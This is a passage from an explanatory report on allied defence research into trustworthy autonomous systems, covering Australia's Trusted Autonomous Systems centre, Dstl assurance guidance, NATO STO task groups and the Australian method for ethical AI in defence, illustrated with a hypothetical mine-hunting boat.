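# Trustworthy autonomy in allied defence research: Australia, the United Kingdom and NATO

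## What trustworthy autonomy means and who researches it

Trustworthy autonomy research asks when people should rely on machines that choose some of their own actions, and how the makers of those machines can show that this reliance is justified. These questions matter to armed forces because they want to send machines where a person cannot easily take over, and because mistakes there can kill. Australia, the United Kingdom, NATO and the United States have all paid for this research.

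A hypothetical but ordinary case illustrates most of the vocabulary. An uncrewed boat searches for sea mines in the approach to a port. It tows a sonar, and when the sonar detects a suspicious object on the seabed, the boat lowers a small underwater vehicle with a lamp and a camera. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, then labels the object "mine" or "rock". Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of pictures from clear water. A navy then sends the boat to an estuary, where silt scatters the lamplight and a mine shows up as a grey smear. The classifier still gives each object a label and a confidence score, but the scores may not drop as the pictures get worse. The operator sees a neat map with nearly every object marked as a rock, much like the map of a clear bay the week before.

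### Trust, and whether the machine deserves it

The boat has autonomy, meaning it can choose its own actions towards a set goal, within limits people have fixed, without step-by-step instruction. People told it to survey a channel and stay inside a box on the chart, and it chooses its path and which lumps to look at again. The UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl (the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory), uses a slightly narrower definition. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a plain-language Dstl guide updated in December 2021, defines a system as autonomous when it uses artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action. Dstl distinguishes autonomy from automation by what happens in a situation nobody anticipated. An autopilot that holds a heading is automated, whereas an autonomous system can respond to something its designers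 never programmed in. That ability is why people want autonomous systems, and also why their behaviour is hard to vouch for.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. Either can change without the other, and nobody may notice. In the estuary, the boat became less trustworthy as soon as it entered brown water, but the operator trusted it as much as before because nothing on the screen gave a reason not to. Such over-reliance may lead to a tanker entering a channel that still has a mine in it.

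Under-reliance is the opposite mistake. Suppose the operator hears about the estuary and from then on sends divers to check every "rock", even in the clear bay where the classifier does very well. The divers work next to live mines for almost no gain, and the port stays shut for days longer than necessary. A campaign to raise trust in autonomous systems could also do harm if the systems are bad. Researchers want trust that rises and falls with trustworthiness, which they often call calibrated trust. Dstl describes the same two errors in whole organisations, which can adopt a system too soon, when it is still unsafe, or too late, after missing valuable opportunities.

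### Why a learned model is hard to check

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave as required in its intended use. Engineers call the conditions for which they design and assure a system its operating context. These include place, weather, sensors, users and, in military work, the adversary. A boat can have strong assurance for a bay and none for an estuary, even with the same software. Dstl notes that assurance is not a guarantee. It also tells developers to look for evidence against their own system, because anyone who finds none has probably not looked hard enough.

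Assurance draws on two kinds of checking. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, or in Dstl's shorthand, "did we build the thing right?" Validation checks that the specification is right for the task, or "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the navy's contract required the boat's classifier to find 98 of every 100 mines in an agreed set of test pictures, and it did. The boat would pass verification but fail validation, because every agreed picture came from clear water and the navy also works in estuaries. More testing on the same pictures would not reveal the problem.

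With conventional software, an engineer can usually trace such a failure. For the part of the boat's software that keeps it away from other ships, someone writes a requirement ("stay at least 200 metres from any vessel"), breaks it into smaller requirements about radar readings and rudder angles, and writes code for each of them. If a test fails, the engineer can work back from the code to the requirements and find which is wrong.

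Nobody can write that chain for "recognise a mine". Experienced people can recognise one by eye, but they cannot list rules that would cover every angle, every growth of weed and every half-buried casing, which is why developers use machine learning. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its labels match the examples. An inspector can read these numbers afterwards, but none of them stands for "round with horns".

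Dstl says that training data "partially expresses requirements". Pictures of mines in clear water amount to a requirement about clear water, but they set none for silt. The developers had no pictures from estuaries, but they never decided that the boat could fail there, and a reviewer will find no record of such a decision. Another part of the specification is in the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce. Missing a mine should add more to that score than mistaking a rock for a mine, and somebody has to choose how much more, often without realising that they are setting military policy. When the finished model fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can add pictures, change the score and retrain, but the result is a different model that needs testing again.

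Designers try to solve this by making the boat detect when the water has changed. Dstl lists inputs that do not match the training data as a type of failure that a well-designed system should handle, but concedes that developers can struggle to say how far an input may differ from that data before the system becomes unsafe to use. Slightly cloudy water is probably fine and the estuary is not, so developers have to set a numerical threshold somewhere between the two.

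Researchers use two more terms, robustness and explainability, for properties of the model itself. Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs change, whether by accident, as when silt clouds the water, or by an adversary's design, as when a mine is shaped to look like a boulder. Explainability is how well a person can understand why a model gave a particular output. For example, it would help the operator to know that the classifier relied on the sharp shadow a mine casts in clear water, because it might then fail in murky water, where there are no sharp shadows.

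### Safety cases and two kinds of assurance

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long had to persuade a sceptical outsider that something is safe enough, and they do it with a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People say "assurance case" when the goal is wider than safety. For the boat, a very small one might read:

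- Claim: where a diver could see at least four metres, the boat finds at least 98 of every 100 mines it passes over.
- Argument: the trials covered the seabeds, depths and light of the intended use, and below four metres the boat stops and calls an operator.
- Evidence: the boat found all 150 dummy mines that an independent team laid at six sites, and its logs show that it stopped every time the water clouded.

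If the true miss rate were 2 per cent, the chance of finding 150 dummy mines in a row would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or a little under 5 per cent. An unbroken run of that length therefore supports a miss rate below 2 per cent with roughly 95 per cent confidence. To support a miss rate of one in ten thousand in the same way, the team would have to lay about 30,000 dummies, which is impractical for any navy. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent of each other and resemble real conditions, so 150 dummies on one patch of sand on one sunny afternoon would be much weaker evidence.

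If a boat is tested in clear water and then works in murky water, the test evidence is still true but no longer applies to the conditions where the boat is working. A safety case states the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim, so critics can challenge it. The University of York has a step-by-step method, AMLAS, for building safety cases for machine-learned components.

Dstl says the amount of evidence needed depends on risk, meaning the likelihood and consequence of failure, and on exposure, meaning how many systems operate and for how long. A handful of boats used for a few weeks may need less evidence than an airliner fleet that flies for decades. In 2021, Dstl said the question of how much evidence is enough was otherwise unanswered.

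Researchers also differ over where to look for evidence. Algorithmic assurance bases confidence mainly on measurable or provable properties of the model or software. For the boat, that would mean error rates at each level of cloudiness, or a mathematical proof that small changes to a picture cannot change its label. Socio-technical assurance bases confidence on the whole arrangement of machine, operators, training, command and law. For the boat, that would include whether the operator has practised in estuaries and has time to question a label, and which officer may declare the channel open.

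### Who does the research, and who pays

Australia's main government body in this field is the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the defence department's research arm, which is funded from the defence budget. Australia also set up a centre for the subject, the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre. Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme is a separate civil programme supported by the public research funder UKRI. The final report of TAS-S (2024) describes the work of the programme's security branch, at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, from 2020 to 2024.

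Dstl is an executive agency of the Ministry of Defence, so it has its own chief executive but is part of the ministry, which provides most of its funding. It does some research in-house and commissions a good deal from outside organisations. Dstl's *Building Blocks for AI and Autonomy* (2020) describes work with other government departments, universities, suppliers and partners, and calls its readers "our customers".

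The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) came out of a decision at the 2010 Lisbon summit to reform the alliance's agencies. The reform merged a research organisation with an undersea research centre, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization*. The STO has little money of its own for most of its work, and member nations pay their own scientists to take part, according to its *CPoW 2024* (2024), the public version of its collaborative programme of work. The exception is its maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy, which operates NATO's two research ships and whose customers fund its research directly. The collaborative programme had 343 activities under way at the start of 2024.

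A study starts with an idea that at least four nations support. A committee of national representatives must endorse the proposal unanimously, and it then goes ahead unless the STO's governing board objects within two weeks. If the idea needs developing, an exploratory team looks into it first. The work itself is usually done by a research task group, a team from several nations that studies one question for up to three years and then produces a technical report. Because the members' home institutions pay for the work, a task group can compare national projects and pool their lessons, but it would struggle to build and test a large system unless one of the nations supplied it.

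In 2024 the STO had seven such committees, six panels and a modelling and simulation group. Two panels matter most here. The Human Factors and Medicine panel deals with the health and performance of people in military settings, and its topics range from aircrew fatigue and diet supplements to human-autonomy teaming. This is NATO's usual name for human-machine teaming, which means designing work so that people and machines share a task, each doing what it does best. The panel also sponsored a task group on meaningful human control, the requirement that people can make informed, timely choices that steer an AI-based system and stay responsible for its effects. The group's report came out in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

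The Information Systems Technology panel covers command systems, communications, cyber security and intelligence, and especially artificial intelligence. In 2024 it started task groups on AI assurance and security and on defending machine-learning systems against adversarial attacks, among others. Each study's code combines the panel's initials with a number, so HFM-330 is the human-control group and IST-215 is the AI assurance group. The panels' work divides roughly into socio-technical and algorithmic assurance, though they also run joint activities, such as a workshop on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI.

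Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO* (2026) reported that a French general, Patrick Aufort, became head of the office that runs the programme on 1 July 2026, in the middle of a restructuring. Tampere Universities' *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role* reports that the new structure has nine committees and adds "Capability Coordination Groups" meant to tie research to military needs. That article is a second-hand account written with AI assistance, and its details may be wrong.

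In the United States, Congress funds the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) through the defence budget. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, who typically stay for a few years, pay companies and universities to work on a defined technical goal for a fixed period. A manager can therefore fund a large piece of work towards a single goal, whereas an STO task group depends on what its members contribute. Several DARPA programmes have dealt with explaining, protecting and assuring learned models.

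The United States is a member of the STO and co-leads some of its studies, so these bodies don't divide into allies on one side and Americans on the other. In 2024 an American, Patrick Mason, chaired the Human Factors and Medicine panel. The STO held its symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems in McLean, Virginia, in October 2025, according to a call for papers from the NATO S&T Journal. Australia is outside NATO, but the STO also admits partner nations to its work. Any contrast between "allied" and "US" research is therefore between programmes, in what each funder asks for and how it pays, and the same scientist may have worked on both kinds.

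## Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre

The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre was a not-for-profit company that used federal and Queensland government money to get Australian industry to build autonomous machines for the armed forces. The federal government announced it in July 2017, and it started work in mid-2018. It took over from Tyche, a research programme inside DSTG.

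### From the Tyche programme to a company

DSTG had paid for Tyche since July 2015. Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's chief defence scientist, gave the reason in his foreword to Scholz, Bolia and colleagues' *Program Tyche Biennial Report 2015/16 & 2016/17* (2017). Australia already ran robots well in places it controlled. At Port Botany in Sydney, automated machines move containers in a yard that people stay out of, and the machines shut down when a crew has to go in for repairs. The military's ScanEagle drones had flown 6,200 missions in Afghanistan, but with remote pilots and in uncontested airspace. Zelinsky wanted machines that could work against a determined adversary, in conditions that could not be controlled in this way and where failure would have serious consequences.

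Jason Scholz, who led Tyche, suggested four possible reasons why such machines were always "just around the corner": they weren't resilient enough, they weren't smart enough, people didn't trust them, or they had the wrong kind of intelligence. Each had its own research theme. Most projects were small, and many paired a DSTG scientist with a university academic. One pair worked on methods for machines to plan when the result of an action cannot be known in advance. Their methods included "anti-goals", outcomes the machine must avoid whatever its other goals.

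Another project, with Macquarie University, studied what qualities a machine would need before people trusted it to make or recommend life-and-death decisions. Its researchers ran psychological experiments based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing some people to save others, with the military details removed. Participants did not reason uniformly about how many lives saved would justify a given number lost. The researchers therefore gave up on copying human judgement. They recommended that designers choose variables they could defend in law, build an algorithm from them, and then test whether military personnel trusted it.

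Tyche published 58 papers in 2015/16. By then the government had made much more money available for the subject. The 2016 Defence White Paper named trusted autonomous systems as one of nine areas for the Next Generation Technologies Fund. DSTG managed the fund, which had A$730 million to spend over ten years. Zelinsky wrote that Tyche would move into a new centre, a partnership of Defence, industry and universities. Some of its people moved too, including Scholz, who became the centre's chief executive, and Simon Ng, a contributor to the Tyche report who later became chief technology officer.

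Jim McDowell, the centre's first chair, drew up the formation plan with a panel of experts from industry, universities, Defence and the British laboratory Dstl, according to Australian Defence Magazine. The panel included Ian Chubb, a former Australian chief scientist, and Hugh Durrant-Whyte, then chief scientific adviser to the UK Ministry of Defence. The founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the munitions and drone company DefendTex, RMIT University in Melbourne, and DSTG on behalf of the Defence Department. The centre launched on 23 May 2018 at an international robotics conference (Australian Department of Defence, 2018).

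The government described its contribution as A$50 million over seven years, but GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), an entry in the federal register of grants, lists a term of about six years and three months, from 26 March 2018 to 30 June 2024. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, a guide to the scheme, puts the annual funding at A$8 million, which comes to A$50 million over that term. The register's total is A$55 million because it includes goods and services tax. Defence awarded the grant without an open competition, according to the register. Queensland matched the federal money with A$50 million, part of it in kind, and got the centre's headquarters in Brisbane.

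### How a project worked

Australia has run cooperative research centres since 1990, more than 215 of them according to DSTG's guide. A civil centre brings companies and researchers together around a shared subject. Defence kept that structure but chose the subject and required each centre to work towards military goals. The minister approved the chair's plan and the funding, the new company signed a grant agreement, and the industry department monitored the company's progress and made the payments.

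The company then worked up project proposals with its members and a scientific and engineering advisory panel, and its board approved them and chose who would take part. An industrial firm had to lead every project. According to Scholz (2021), in slides from his time as chief executive, the board relied on the Heilmeier Catechism in its selection. This is a list of questions that George Heilmeier, a director of DARPA in the 1970s, put to people who wanted funding: what are you trying to do, who cares, what will it cost, and what tests will show whether it worked?

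Defence and industry both had to contribute. Scholz calls this "skin in the game", and his project list names an army, navy, air force or other sponsor for the work. The centre, the navy and the lead firm, Thales, funded the mine-clearance project described below. Universities did research that the firm needed, such as perception or route planning. DSTG contributed scientists and let projects use intellectual property the government already owned. It was also a founding member of the company, so the department that paid for the centre was represented in it.

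Projects had a fixed life, and each of the three described below ended with a demonstration. The lead firm or another industrial participant generally owned the new intellectual property, while Defence received a royalty-free licence to use it for research. The firm therefore had something to sell, and Defence would normally have to go back to it to put the result into service. The published steps do not include a safety case or any other standard of evidence that a project had to meet before it closed.

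### Clearing mines from a beach

The centre's "Mine Counter Measures in a Day" project aimed to send a team of machines, instead of divers, to clear mines close to beaches. Navies usually clear deeper water with specialised ships, but near the shore the job falls to divers, who work among waves, currents and stirred-up sand. Thales had led the centre's maritime work since 2018, and ministers announced the project in August 2020. The Australian Department of Defence's *Revolutionising future mine countermeasure technology* (2020) describes it as a five-year project worth A$15 million.

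Flinders University's *Underwater crawler to detect mines* describes what each partner contributed. Flinders and the German company iSeaMC made a vehicle that crawls along the seabed. The University of Sydney worked on an underwater vehicle that can hover, and the small firm Mission Systems worked on a surface craft for the surf zone. The University of Technology Sydney wrote the software that plans the vehicles' mission. Western Sydney University and another small firm, ineni Realtime, made the screens operators use to watch and manage the vehicles.

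The partners spent October and November 2022 integrating these systems in a Flinders laboratory and tested them at Christies Beach in Adelaide on 29 November. A final demonstration followed in Sydney. By then, Thales described a three-year project with investments of over A$14 million. The machines mapped the minefield, identified "mine-like objects" and placed a simulated charge against each target.

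Thales's closing statement gives no detection rate, false-alarm count or clearance time, although the project's name implies a claim about time. Thales recognised that cloudiness and depth change constantly in shallow water, but it does not report how reliable the labels remained as the water clouded, or whether the operator's screen showed any loss of reliability. The interface offered predictive visualisations and a live digital model of the scene, which could help an operator judge the system or, like the neat map of the estuary, hide its mistakes. The public account of this project therefore does not establish whether the system deserved to be called "trusted".

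### Driving old armoured vehicles without a crew

BAE Systems Australia's project was called TAGVIEW, for Trusted Autonomous Ground Vehicles in Electronic Warfare. It was meant to let several uncrewed vehicles operate at the same time, carrying out a mission while identifying and avoiding threats. The software could use cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and internal navigation, and it worked with BAE's existing vehicle control system. The University of Melbourne, the University of Adelaide's machine-learning institute and DSTG took part.

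The four-year programme had finished by February 2024, when ASDNews reprinted BAE's statement as *Laying the Groundwork for a Next Generation Trusted Autonomous Capability*. BAE had installed TAGVIEW on several M113s, tracked troop carriers of a 1960s design, which it had converted to run with or without a crew. The vehicles carried out planned relocations, supply runs and sweep searches. The centre reviewed technical progress and helped to design the trials, so BAE did not design them alone.

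The army's representative, Lieutenant Colonel Rachael Ayoub, said the successful demonstration showed that upgrades to existing vehicles could "create trusted autonomy", and that a human would stay in the loop and direct the system. Her argument is partly socio-technical, because the person directing the vehicles is one reason to accept them. But the evidence for it is thin, since BAE's statement does not give the distance the vehicles drove, how often a person had to intervene, or whether anyone jammed their radios or navigation signals. Jamming seems an obvious test, because the project's name includes electronic warfare.

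BAE has kept working on uncrewed vehicles. *Autonomous uncrewed ground vehicle trials completed in Australia by BAE Systems* (Taylor, 2026) reports trials of a newer vehicle, ATLAS, with remote driving, navigation between set points and a mode that senses and avoids obstacles. The article does not mention TAGVIEW, so it does not show whether the new vehicle uses the earlier software.

### Teaching aircraft to work as a team

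The aircraft project, Boeing's Cognitive ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), was meant to let an operator give a team of aircraft a task and leave the flying and coordination to them. If one aircraft failed at its part or a threat appeared, the others would adjust. Onboard software would find targets in the camera images.

Scholz's slides describe how the team tested this. It developed the software in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the aircraft and their surroundings. Before anything flew, it tested the software by running the whole mission virtually with real hardware components connected to the simulation. Finally, it carried out a real-world demonstration from start to finish. The project was complete by spring 2021.

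Of the three, this project has the clearest route from one kind of evidence to the next. Faults that appear in simulation do little harm, and each later stage checks an assumption made in the one before. The decision-making part used a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that people write and can read. An engineer can find out what the aircraft will do if it loses a partner by following the branches. The image classifier can't be inspected this way, and the team trained it partly on synthetic scenes, so its results in simulation would count for little until someone had compared the synthetic pictures with real ones. According to the slides, the real demonstration was successful, and further work was planned on image processing and faster retraining, but they include no error rates. The case for calling the system "trusted" rested on a sensible sequence of tests, but the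 centre did not publish the results.

### What the industry-led model gained and lost

The argument for letting firms lead is that research is often abandoned because nobody builds the product. A university group finishes a prototype, publishes and moves on to the next grant. A company that has invested its own money and owns the result has a reason to continue, and is also likely to know what a customer will pay for.

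In one of the centre's projects, the small firms Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics developed Athena AI, which recognises objects in images and presents the information to a human decision-maker. The product later won several million dollars in investment and military orders, according to a Defence Connect account of the centre's first six years. That account is promotional and relies heavily on the centre's chief executive, Glen Schafer. Another firm, Consunet, was a minor participant in a planned Lockheed Martin project in 2018 and came to lead its own project on software that allocates radio frequencies among many users. Lockheed Martin, an engineering lead on Australia's new air battle management system, was bringing that software into the programme.

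The model also produced projects quickly. Less than three years after the company opened, Scholz counted 14 projects and two other activities, with more than A$250 million in total commitments. Schafer later counted 23 projects and the same two activities. The A$250 million represents commitments rather than spending and probably combines those of all partners, but the slides do not break it down.

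Basic research seems to have done worse. Firms probably had little reason to fund work on anti-goals, or experiments on how people weigh lives, because neither leads to a product within a few years. The titles on the 2021 project list suggest that nearly all the projects were meant to build systems, such as expendable search drones, glide drones, high-altitude balloons and mine-clearance systems. Tyche's harder questions about trust went mainly to the two "common-good" activities, one on ethics and law and the other on assurance. In a leaflet for Queensland's defence industry, Trusted Autonomous Systems said that this kind of support set the centre apart, but gave its aim as improving the competitiveness of Australian industry.

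Results also stayed private. The grant register does not mark the centre's outputs as confidential, so the grant may not be the reason. Firms that own a product have their own reasons to keep its test data private, and some military results would be secret under any model. In his slides, Scholz offered project updates only to Defence and a weekly newsletter to everyone else. Those updates may well contain good measurements, but researchers elsewhere cannot learn from a classifier's failures in the surf if only Thales and the navy have seen them.

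Schafer pointed to another difficulty, which may explain more than secrecy does. He told Defence Connect that the centre had struggled with a lack of established, suitable requirements for assurance and accreditation. If nobody has decided what evidence an uncrewed mine-hunter needs, a project manager has no standard to meet, and the project naturally ends with a demonstration. The centre tried to fill that gap through its common-good work, with codes of practice and approval routes for vessels and aircraft, and a toolkit for ethical and legal risks. But its engineering projects had to start before most of these existed. Schafer also tended to talk about trust as acceptance, saying that technology without trust becomes obsolete because nobody will use it. Whether people accept a technology is a separate question from whether it is trustworthy.

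The centre depended only partly on its federal grant. The grant paid for six of the 23 projects and one of the two common-good activities, Schafer said, and the centre also drew on money from Queensland and direct funding from the armed forces. The engineering projects could therefore find other sponsors. Shared work on law, ethics and assurance most needed a long public grant. Any one sponsor has less reason to fund it, since every firm benefits from it and none can sell it.

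The programme's rules called for a yearly evaluation by Defence and an external one in the second-to-last year. By 2021 Scholz was reporting a "successful" external review by a team under Ian Chubb. Chubb had sat on the panel that helped to plan the centre, so he was not a fully independent judge of its design. The slides do not include the review's findings.

### After June 2024

The grant's term ended on 30 June 2024. The rules allowed Defence to extend a centre once, by up to three years, to complete its programme. The register lists only one change to this grant, a correction of the amount in May 2020. It lists no later end date.

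The company continued for a time. Schafer was still speaking as its chief executive when Thales announced the end of the mine project, which Navy Leaders reported on 3 December 2024 in *Three-Year Australian Mine Countermeasures Project Concludes With Coastal Exercise*. An undated Queensland Government directory entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, describes the company as "formerly known as Defence CRC TAS Limited" and lists it in Brisbane with between 20 and 100 research staff. Stoago's *What does DEFENCE CRC TAS LIMITED do for the Australian Government?*, an automated compilation of federal contract data, lists four Defence contracts with the company in each of 2024 and 2025, and an active business registration in 2026. The compilation is a weak source because it files some of the centre's contracts under headings such as lighting fixtures. An active registration also does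 not show that anyone is doing research.

Most likely, the federal grant ended on schedule and the company continued as a smaller contractor to Defence, at least into 2025. Neither Defence nor Queensland appears to have announced a closure, an extension or a successor, so it is unclear whether the centre is still operating as of October 2026.

Two other bodies could be mistaken for the centre's successor. One is the Centre for Advanced Defence Research in Robotics and Autonomous Systems, a university network for defence robotics. The University of Adelaide's *CADR-RAS 2024 Showcase* (2024) reported that the network had 11 universities and 22 sponsored projects in August 2024. It was already running those projects weeks after the grant's term ended, and nothing ties it to the older centre's staff or funding.

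The other is a new national scheme. In August 2026 Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) described the first of a series of "Defence Research Centres", which bring together Defence, industry and universities as the old scheme did. This time Defence will choose the lead partner by competition, and the first centre will study energy for military operations rather than autonomy.

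Schafer told Defence Connect that he hoped the centre could "continue to play a role". He described three of its products as a legacy: an online gateway for operators of uncrewed systems, the toolkit for responsible military AI, and a code of practice for autonomous vessels. All three will need revising as the law and the technology change, and he did not say who would do it.

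## The Australian method for ethical AI in defence

The published steps for a project at the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre included no standard of evidence, but the centre's staff helped to write an ethics procedure that any military AI project could follow. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a DSTG technical report that Defence released in February 2021, sets out the procedure. Kate Devitt, who worked for both DSTG and the centre, wrote it with Jason Scholz, who ran the centre; Michael Gan, an air force officer; and Robert Bolia, a DSTG scientist.

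According to its cover, the report "does not represent an official position of Defence". It gives the views of people who attended one workshop. Later writers sometimes treat it as more official than that. For example, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, count it among the sets of ethics principles that national defence institutions have issued.

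### A vote on ethics in Canberra

The workshop ran in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations. They came from the armed forces, universities, the International Committee of the Red Cross and arms companies such as BAE Systems and Thales. The organisers gave each of eight tables a different military use of AI, such as applying force, supplying troops or managing personnel. They left out command because it overlapped with everything else and might confuse civilians. They conceded, however, that AI may well change command more than any other function.

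On a website called BetterBeliefs, participants could post a "hypothesis", a simple proposition that a reasonable person might accept or reject, and attach evidence for or against it. The evidence ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers. Other participants rated the evidence and voted on the hypothesis. Only 56 of the 104 participants used the site, and they produced 84 hypotheses, 227 pieces of evidence and 964 votes.

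A hypothesis went forward if it had more than two pieces of evidence, more than 11 contributors, a high enough evidence score and agreement from more than 80 per cent of voters. The organisers then consulted DSTG, the armed forces and the centre, compared the results with existing ethics frameworks, and sorted what remained into 20 topics under five headings called facets.

This procedure measured agreement among the people who attended and chose to vote. Each hypothesis received about 11 votes on average, and with twelve voters, ten in favour would have cleared the 80 per cent threshold. The same group scored the evidence. The topics are therefore a sensible list of what informed people worried about in 2019. The authors call the data "patchy" and recommend further workshops. Devitt was also chief executive of the company that licensed BetterBeliefs, an interest she declared in an appendix.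 Defence used the site free of charge.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the system does? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Human factors; confidence; transparency; resilience; scope (how far to rely on the AI); integration; effectiveness |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety; testing; misuse; supply chains; dependence on foreign suppliers; software that guides an operator through a decision; people whose data the AI uses |
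| Law | What keeps its use lawful? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record does it leave? | Accountability; explainability |

Some topics lead to precise engineering requirements. Under "confidence", for example, Devitt and colleagues want a classifier to report how likely its label is to be correct and whether the object belongs to any class it learned. A neural network's usual output score cannot provide the second. The mine-hunting boat in the estuary had no warning that an object might be outside the classes it had learned.

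The law facet has no equivalent in Australia's civil AI principles, because civilians do not have to distinguish combatants from non-combatants. The report's main example is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The hospital had given its location to military forces. Scholz and the ethicist Jai Galliott had already proposed that weapons should carry a minimal form of ethical AI that only prevents clearly forbidden acts, for instance by recognising a red cross and diverting the strike. Devitt and colleagues point out that an enemy could exploit this by painting a red cross on an unprotected target, which is itself a war crime, so designers would have to plan for deception.

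### The checklist, the matrix and the programme plan

After the workshop the organisers wrote three tools for project teams and contractors, which were still under internal review when the report came out.

The development team starts with the checklist, at the design stage, and should return to it as the system changes. It consists of six instructions, and the team answers them in prose:

- describe the military context;
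- explain the types of decision the AI supports;
- explain how it works with its operators and what prevents misuse;
- explain which ethical or other frameworks the team will use;
- employ experts in fields such as military ethics, law and human factors;
- use appropriate methods of verification and validation.

For the mine-hunting boat, the team might describe the context as the approaches to a port in clear water, and the decisions as one operator's successive choices about which objects divers should inspect. Specifying "clear water" would be useful because it might prompt someone to ask about estuaries. But the team itself decides which testing methods are appropriate, and no answer on the checklist counts as a failure.

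The team next fills in the ethical risk matrix, a table recording each risk, the planned response and who is responsible. Devitt and colleagues include one completed row, which the table below shows beside an invented row for the boat.

| Column | Published example | Mine-hunting boat (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "AI project activity" | Train the mine classifier |
| Ethical issue | Unjust biases in the algorithm | Confidence scores stay high in cloudy water |
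| Risk | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate bias and remove it | Add estuary pictures; make the boat stop when the water clouds |
| Timeline | First two quarters | Before sea trials |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, for example through more support from stakeholders | The operator gets a warning instead of a confident "rock" |
| Person responsible | "Stakeholder #1" | Lead engineer for the classifier |
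| Status | 50% complete | Pictures collected; stopping rule untested |

The boat's row records that the scores don't fall as the water gets cloudier. The team rates the risk as high, assigns it to the lead engineer, and agrees on two actions and a deadline. If the boat later misses a mine in an estuary, an investigator can find out who agreed to fix the problem and when, whereas without the row the risk might not have been assigned to anyone.

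The risk column is of limited help because the team estimates the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody deals with the issue. A missed mine threatens the crew of a tanker, whereas a risk to the project could be a delay or a cancelled contract. The two may coincide, but a bias that nobody notices could harm many people without harming the project. The published example has the same weakness in its outcome column, where the benefit is support from stakeholders. Its status, "50% complete", measures how much of the work the team has done, so a reader cannot tell how much bias remains.

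For a larger programme, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP) if an ethical risk assessment exceeds a threshold. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* does not specify the threshold or who carries out the assessment. It includes a draft data item description, the contract document that tells a supplier what a plan must contain. Under this draft, the contractor would have to name its legal and ethical experts, list the design milestones for legal and ethical tests, explain how it will supervise subcontractors, and describe how it will answer the questions behind all five facets.

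Defence would use the plan to follow progress and prepare its weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Defence could also enforce the LEAPP as part of a contract, which it could not do with the checklist or matrix. But the published version was only an example, awaiting comments from Defence and industry. It cites an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" with Xs in place of the document number.

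### The trial on Athena AI

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of the method of the same name on Athena AI, an image-recognition product for targeting support that came from one of the centre's projects. The product's classifier looks for people and objects that a soldier may not lawfully attack, such as someone surrendering, a wounded person, a non-combatant or a building with a protected symbol, and alerts the operator.

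A former military legal officer wrote scenarios about difficult decisions made with little intelligence, and academics, Defence scientists and industry reviewed them. Philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and human-factors specialists then worked with the project team on how software could support the law of war and a force's rules of engagement. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the neural network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

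The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, to consider what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. The team added the risks it found to the matrix. At each project milestone, it checked whether it had mitigated each risk, closed it through a design choice or still had to monitor it.

The results Roberson and colleagues report are changes to the design and to how the team worked. The team can trace every neural network to its training data and its test results on unseen video. The operator can see the system's confidence and the probability of blast damage. Commanders and operators need training in when to trust the AI and when to cross-check it.

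The article gives no rows from the matrix, no error rates and no comparison with a similar project that did not use the method. The most important number would be how often Athena AI misses a protected person, such as a surrendering soldier. An operator used to its alerts may over-rely on them, like the mine-hunting operator, and take a screen without one as permission to fire, even though it means only that the software has not detected a protected person.

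The article is also a weak test of the method because of its timing. The Athena project began in 2018 and held its legal and ethical workshops in 2019, before the method was published. According to Roberson and colleagues, some of the project's techniques became tools in the method, so it isn't surprising that Athena AI and the method fit together.

The judges were not independent either. Stephen Bornstein worked for Athena AI, the company that built the system. Four of his five co-authors worked for the centre, which had helped to design the ethical and legal support. Two of them, Devitt and Scholz, had written the method. The fifth, the law professor Rain Liivoja, had co-led the centre's work on ethics and law. Bornstein and his co-authors announced an independent evaluation by DSTG's human-autonomy team, but DSTG had published the method and was a founding member of the centre. They also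 planned to work with the University of the Sunshine Coast on ways of measuring performance.

The method's developers say little about what went wrong. They had to invent new plans for tracking ethical and legal matters, and such work takes firms time and money. They admit that industry would not adopt the method widely without mandates, for instance in buying and testing equipment.

### The trial on an imagined command system

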